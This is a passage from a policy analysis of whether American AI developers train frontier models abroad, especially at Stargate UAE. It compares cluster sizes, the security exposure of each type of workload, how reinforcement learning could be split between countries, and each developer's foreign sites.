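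China has little reason to send its scarce advanced chips to the Gulf for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its AI chip production at 1 to 4% of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. They also judge that China has more than enough land and electricity to run every chip it can make.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. About 20 such centres would match the capacity Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE in January 2028.

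Gulf states seeking other partners have also recently turned to France. Just Security notes that MGX increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris that will serve Mistral, and that Saudi Arabia's state oil company invested in the French quantum-computing firm Pasqal. China is a more realistic supplier of cloud services and smaller clusters, and could become a stronger one if its chip production grew.

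Even then, the argument would support selling American chips to the UAE, not training a frontier model there. The UAE can already buy those chips under the July 2026 rule, and it could still do so if a developer kept its largest run in Texas. If Washington wanted the run in Abu Dhabi for diplomatic reasons, the developer could reasonably ask the government to cover part of any loss.

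## Which workloads go abroad, and what developers have chosen

A developer that wants a site in Abu Dhabi could serve finished models from there and keep its largest training runs at home, or divide the work in some other way. In August 2026 Brookings framed the policy question as which workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It plans to finish its series of papers on the subject by about May 2027. Judging by what developers have built and announced, they already use foreign sites mainly to serve models and keep their biggest clusters in the United States.

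### What each workload exposes

A frontier developer uses its chips for several kinds of work, which differ in what a thief or saboteur could reach and how much damage a stoppage would do.

| Workload | What the site exposes | Effect of a 30-day interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Every checkpoint, the training code and the data; tampering could reach all later copies | Very bad: the next model is late, and few other clusters are big enough to take over |
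| Reinforcement learning | Weights of the next model, updated often, plus the practice tasks and the programs that score them | Very bad if one site does all of it, moderate if several share it |
| Research experiments | Code, unpublished methods and many smaller models | Moderate: research slows, but most experiments can move or wait |
| Serving the newest model | The finished weights, the serving software and customers' data | Bad at once for customers, unless other sites have spare chips |
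| Serving older models | Weights that competitors may have matched, and customers' data | Bad at once for local customers, but the easiest work to move |

Research experiments may be among the worst workloads to send to a foreign site the developer does not trust, although they seem safe because each one is small and can wait. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop the code for a new method from leaking. A competitor that learned the method could use it in every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

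Brookings expects the risks to depend on the workload, who operates the site, and how closely the host country's aims match Washington's. A developer can therefore accept more risk on one factor if it has less on the others. It might serve an older model from machines that G42 runs in Abu Dhabi, or do a large training run in a Norwegian data center that its own staff control.

Serving alone could fill a lot of foreign capacity. Brookings quotes the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", and cites a McKinsey projection that serving will need more energy than training from 2027. It also cites a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear, because strong demand for AI could also lead developers to train larger models. If serving takes more than half of a developer's chips,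 the developer could place nearly half of its fleet abroad without moving any training, and still meet the AI OVERWATCH Act's condition that a trusted company may not keep most of its computing power outside the United States.

### Why reinforcement learning is both training and serving

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that a program can score, such as maths problems with known answers or software with bugs to fix. The model attempts each task several times, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The updated model then tries again. After training a model on a huge collection of text, developers use this stage to teach it to reason through long problems.

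Writing the attempts is the same computation as serving, in which the model reads a task and produces an answer one token at a time. By a rough count, writing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Writing is therefore a quarter of the operations, but chips do it inefficiently because much of their time goes to fetching weights from memory. If they reach 10% of their peak speed when writing and 40% when learning, writing takes 20 units of chip time (2 ÷ 0.1) for every 15 units of learning (6 ÷ 0.4), or 57% of the total. If the developer also discards half of the attempts because the model would learn nothing from them, the share rises to 73%.

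Reinforcement learning can be split between countries, with machines in one generating attempts at problems and machines in another training the model on them. Prime Intellect did this on a small scale in 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by contributors' machines around the world. A frontier developer could train a model in Texas on attempts generated in Abu Dhabi. Because the attempts are text, a round of 16,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each would come to 320 million tokens, or about 1.3 gigabytes. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day on data leaving Abu Dhabi would allow nearly 80 such rounds a day.

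The weights would be harder to handle. The machines in Abu Dhabi would need a recent copy of the model, and for a model of 2 trillion parameters, the Texas site would have to send 4 terabytes each time it updated that copy. That would require a fast outgoing connection from the site the developer most wants to protect. The weights in Abu Dhabi would be only slightly older than those in Texas, so a thief there would get nearly as much as from a full training site. A saboteur there could do less than at a full training site, because the code that adjusts the weights would stay in Texas, but could still corrupt the attempts the model learns from.

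A developer could truthfully call such a site an inference site. Brookings avoids this ambiguity by counting inference for research, along with training, as part of developing frontier models. A promise not to "train" at a site may not cover running models that are still in training, so anyone judging a proposal should ask whether the site will run them. The repealed diffusion rule had the same ambiguity, because a developer could have argued that writing attempts was inference, which BIS did not restrict.

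The temptation to use serving sites for training will grow as developers open more of them. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. When local users are asleep, some of the idle chips could generate attempts at training tasks for the next model at little extra cost.

### Where the largest clusters stand

The five AI data centres with the most computing power are all in the United States. The table gives Epoch AI's late November 2026 estimates for them and adds two foreign sites for comparison. Epoch AI has raised its power estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts since its early November ranking.

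| Site | Chip owner, and user if different | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
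| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 473 MW | 584,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Probably G42, for OpenAI | 200 MW, expected December 2026 | 253,000, expected |

These sites are large enough for a frontier run, but Epoch AI does not record what each one is used for. It warns that developers can run many jobs at once in one data centre, or split its capacity between users.

Epoch AI has probably not missed a larger cluster abroad, although its list covers only part of the world's chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI tracked more than 60 sites, finished or under construction, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Three of the top 60 were in China. Most of the chips outside the list are probably in smaller data centres, since satellites can easily see a site that draws 500 megawatts or more. Epoch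 AI also sets a lower size threshold for foreign sites than for American ones, so large foreign sites should be more likely to appear on the list.

The Malaysian site, in the state of Johor next to Singapore, is already large. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts its cost at $17.9 billion and its computing power at about 40% of Colossus 2's. A slightly older version of Epoch AI's ranking placed it fifth in the world by power. Fortune (2025) linked Johor's building boom to large language models, and contrasted them with older services, such as online games and share trading, for which delays of milliseconds mattered. DayOne was once the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Nobody can count Nusajaya as evidence that American developers train abroad without knowing who owns its chips.

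### How OpenAI describes Stargate UAE

In its May 2025 announcement, OpenAI called Stargate its vision for "building frontier-scale compute capacity around the world" in the service of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI did not mention training anywhere in the announcement. The wording suggests training, but "frontier-scale" describes only the size of a cluster.

OpenAI's specific promises were about using finished models. It would make ChatGPT available across the UAE and help the country's government, hospitals, schools and transport system use its tools. Like the Commerce Department, OpenAI also stressed how many people live within reach of the site, which matters for serving users but not for training. OpenAI did not promise to train models there, but the wording leaves it free to do so later.

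G42 has been more direct. In October 2026 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said AI services could become an export business for the UAE and linked the idea to the campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. This fits G42's earlier emphasis on fast responses for nearby users. But G42 sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in describing the campus this way, and it does not decide what OpenAI runs.

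OpenAI's latest agreements in Abu Dhabi are also about using models. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules. A pilot on food imports already runs on chips inside the UAE through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. The pilot probably runs in a data centre other than Stargate UAE, because Epoch AI listed no working chips there three weeks after the signing. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

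OpenAI also has financial reasons to maintain close ties with Abu Dhabi. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Such an investment could influence where OpenAI builds next.

### The first 200 megawatts

In early December 2026 Khazna was commissioning the two finished buildings, testing their power, cooling and networks before the site took on full work. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the company was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate. In June, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (TradeArabia, 2026) had reported that the campus's first phase should be operational before the end of the year, a deadline Khazna could still narrowly meet.

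Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) gives a cost of $7.6 billion for the first phase and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. It forecasts the full gigawatt by January 2028, which may be too early. Epoch AI based the forecast on a November 2025 satellite image that showed no clear sign of work on further buildings, and assumed that eight more would soon follow. But Telecompaper reported in December 2026 that Khazna was only then mobilising for the next phase. The first two buildings took about 18 months. If the next ones take as long, the full gigawatt cannot be ready before about mid-2028.

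At full load, the first phase would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power and a quarter of Abilene's. It would not be the largest AI site outside the United States, since Nusajaya draws more than twice as much power. The U.S. Department of Commerce was describing the full one-gigawatt project when it used the phrase "largest such deployment outside of the US".

The first phase could still train a strong model. If each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion operations a second, 253,000 of them could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 57 days. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier run in December 2026 would need nearly ten times as many operations. That run would take about 18 months in Abu Dhabi and a little over three months on Colossus 2.

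The gap may not close when Stargate UAE is complete. OpenAI's site in New Mexico should have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), compared with 2 million at the completed Emirati site. The Emirati site is unlikely to be OpenAI's first choice for a large run, but OpenAI could use it if New Mexico were late or busy.

### What the other developers do abroad

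**Microsoft** has the clearest division between training in the United States and serving models abroad. It has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta by fibre so that they can work on the same training job. It also hosted the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, which its president, Brad Smith, has said took place in Iowa, west of Des Moines. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own.

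**Google**'s training locations are the hardest to determine. Its technical reports describe training Gemini models across several data centres but do not name the countries. Its biggest known cluster is in Oklahoma, but it also has data centres in Europe and Asia, including one in Malaysia, and plans to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. In 2024 it agreed with Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund to build an AI hub in that country, which Transformer described as the reported starting point for a $100 billion project. Google could use these foreign sites to serve Search, YouTube and its cloud customers, so they are weak evidence of where it trains.

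In October 2025, Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm were in advanced talks with G42 about joining the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Their presence would increase activity at the site but would not make it a place for frontier training.

Meta runs data centres in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Singapore, which support Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Prometheus and Hyperion, the clusters it has announced for its most ambitious AI work, are in Ohio and Louisiana.

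**xAI** has said publicly that it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on its Colossus cluster in Memphis. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain and a plan to offer Grok across the kingdom. Saudi Arabia has no approved-entity list like the UAE's, so the project depends on export licences. At 500 megawatts, the data centre would be about 40% the size of Colossus 2 today.

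**Anthropic** has taken the firmest public position. In a July 2025 memo to staff, obtained by Wired, Amodei wrote that the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. He was explaining why Anthropic would nevertheless seek Gulf investment. The company uses Amazon's site in Indiana and announced in late 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York. It does accept that finished weights will leave the country, since Amazon serves Claude from cloud regions such as Frankfurt and Tokyo.

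### Smaller sites in allied countries

Norway is the best test of whether developers would train in a friendly country with plenty of power. OpenAI, the Norwegian industrial group Aker and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway* reports that the site is in Kvandal, a hamlet outside the northern town of Narvik, and will run entirely on renewable power. OpenAI was to be an offtaker, a customer that agrees to buy what a project produces.

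TechRadar reported that the plan was for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists an initial capacity of 230 megawatts, which could grow to about 520. The initial site would be about as large as the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and the expanded site would still be smaller than Abilene is now. Here too, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about users, saying the site would help developers, researchers, start-ups and scientists in Europe get the computing they need.

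British projects are smaller. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, also with Nscale, which would start with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000. OpenAI said it would run its models there for public services and other work that has to stay under British jurisdiction. Microsoft and Nscale announced a supercomputer with about 23,000 Nvidia chips in Loughton, near London, to support services in Britain.

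In Japan, SoftBank bought part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai to convert into a 150-megawatt AI data centre. It also has a joint venture with OpenAI that sells AI to Japanese companies. In 2024, Microsoft promised to spend $2.9 billion over two years on cloud and AI capacity in the country.

All of these sites are technically fit for training. Nscale's *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence* advertises its data centres, including those in Loughton and Narvik, for both training and inference, and smaller developers may well train there. By 2026 standards, however, the sites are too small for a frontier training run. The plans date from 2025, so some may have changed.

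Finland and Canada may be better candidates than the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked both above it in their long-war scenario, and neither needs a political bargain over chips. But no American developer has announced a site on the scale of Abilene in either country.

### What would count as a frontier run abroad

A reasonable test is whether an American developer did more than half of a frontier model's training operations, including reinforcement learning, outside the United States. Neither building a large foreign site nor fine-tuning a finished model for local customers would be enough. Good evidence would be a statement from the developer or a technical report that names the site. Without either, satellite images and power records might show a cluster of the right size running steadily for weeks, although a busy serving site could look similar.

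No developer has publicly described a run that meets this test. In the known cases, developers trained in the United States, with GPT-4 in Iowa and Grok in Memphis. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had begun early training work at Abilene. Even G42, an Emirati company, built its Arabic model Jais in 2023 on a Cerebras supercomputer in Santa Clara, California.

The public record is limited, however, because developers seldom name the site where they trained a model. Google's reports are compatible with some of the work having been done in Europe. The test could also miss a run divided between countries. Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of a run's chip time, and generating the model's attempts at tasks takes 60% of that. A developer that generated all the attempts abroad would have moved 30% of the run's chip time, along with recent copies of the weights, and would still pass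 as training at home. Regulators would learn more by asking what share of each run took place in each country.

### Power, law, security or habit

Companies have built record-size sites in Tennessee, Texas and Indiana. If American developers had been unable to find power at home, some of the largest clusters would already be abroad. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, SoftBank's American energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is twice the capacity originally planned for Abu Dhabi, which the UAE is now dividing into smaller sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). The lease shows that OpenAI expects to find the power in the United States, though it does not guarantee that the power will arrive on time.

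Legal restrictions explain more of developers' choices in the Gulf. Exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to the UAE since 2023. In late 2024, Transformer wrote that Altman had reportedly discussed building data centres with the UAE and turned to American sites only after officials in Washington expressed concern. Six months later, with the support of a new president, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. This sequence suggests that political permission mattered a great deal.

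Export licensing cannot explain the pattern in Norway or Britain, where American companies need no licence for their own chips. Fear of theft or missiles does not explain it well either, since few analysts consider Norway much riskier than Texas. Security clearly affects Anthropic's view of the Gulf, but the other developers have given little public evidence that security determined where they built.

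Much of the remaining explanation is that each American site makes the next one more useful. The cloud companies already have land, contractors and engineers in the United States, and Epoch AI notes that many new sites are concentrated near major power lines and fibre networks in the Midwest and South. Microsoft can add a building to a network that already links Wisconsin and Atlanta. A cluster in Narvik or Abu Dhabi would be an ocean away from that network, so it would have to be large enough to do most of a run by itself. Developers that built abroad would lose these advantages, so their preference for American sites is more than habit.

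Timing also partly explains the pattern. Developers chose most of today's large sites in 2024 and early 2025, when the US government was discouraging large clusters in the Gulf. Stargate UAE and xAI's Saudi project resulted from the later, more favourable policy. Both would have to catch up with much larger American sites before OpenAI or xAI could seriously consider them for its largest training run.
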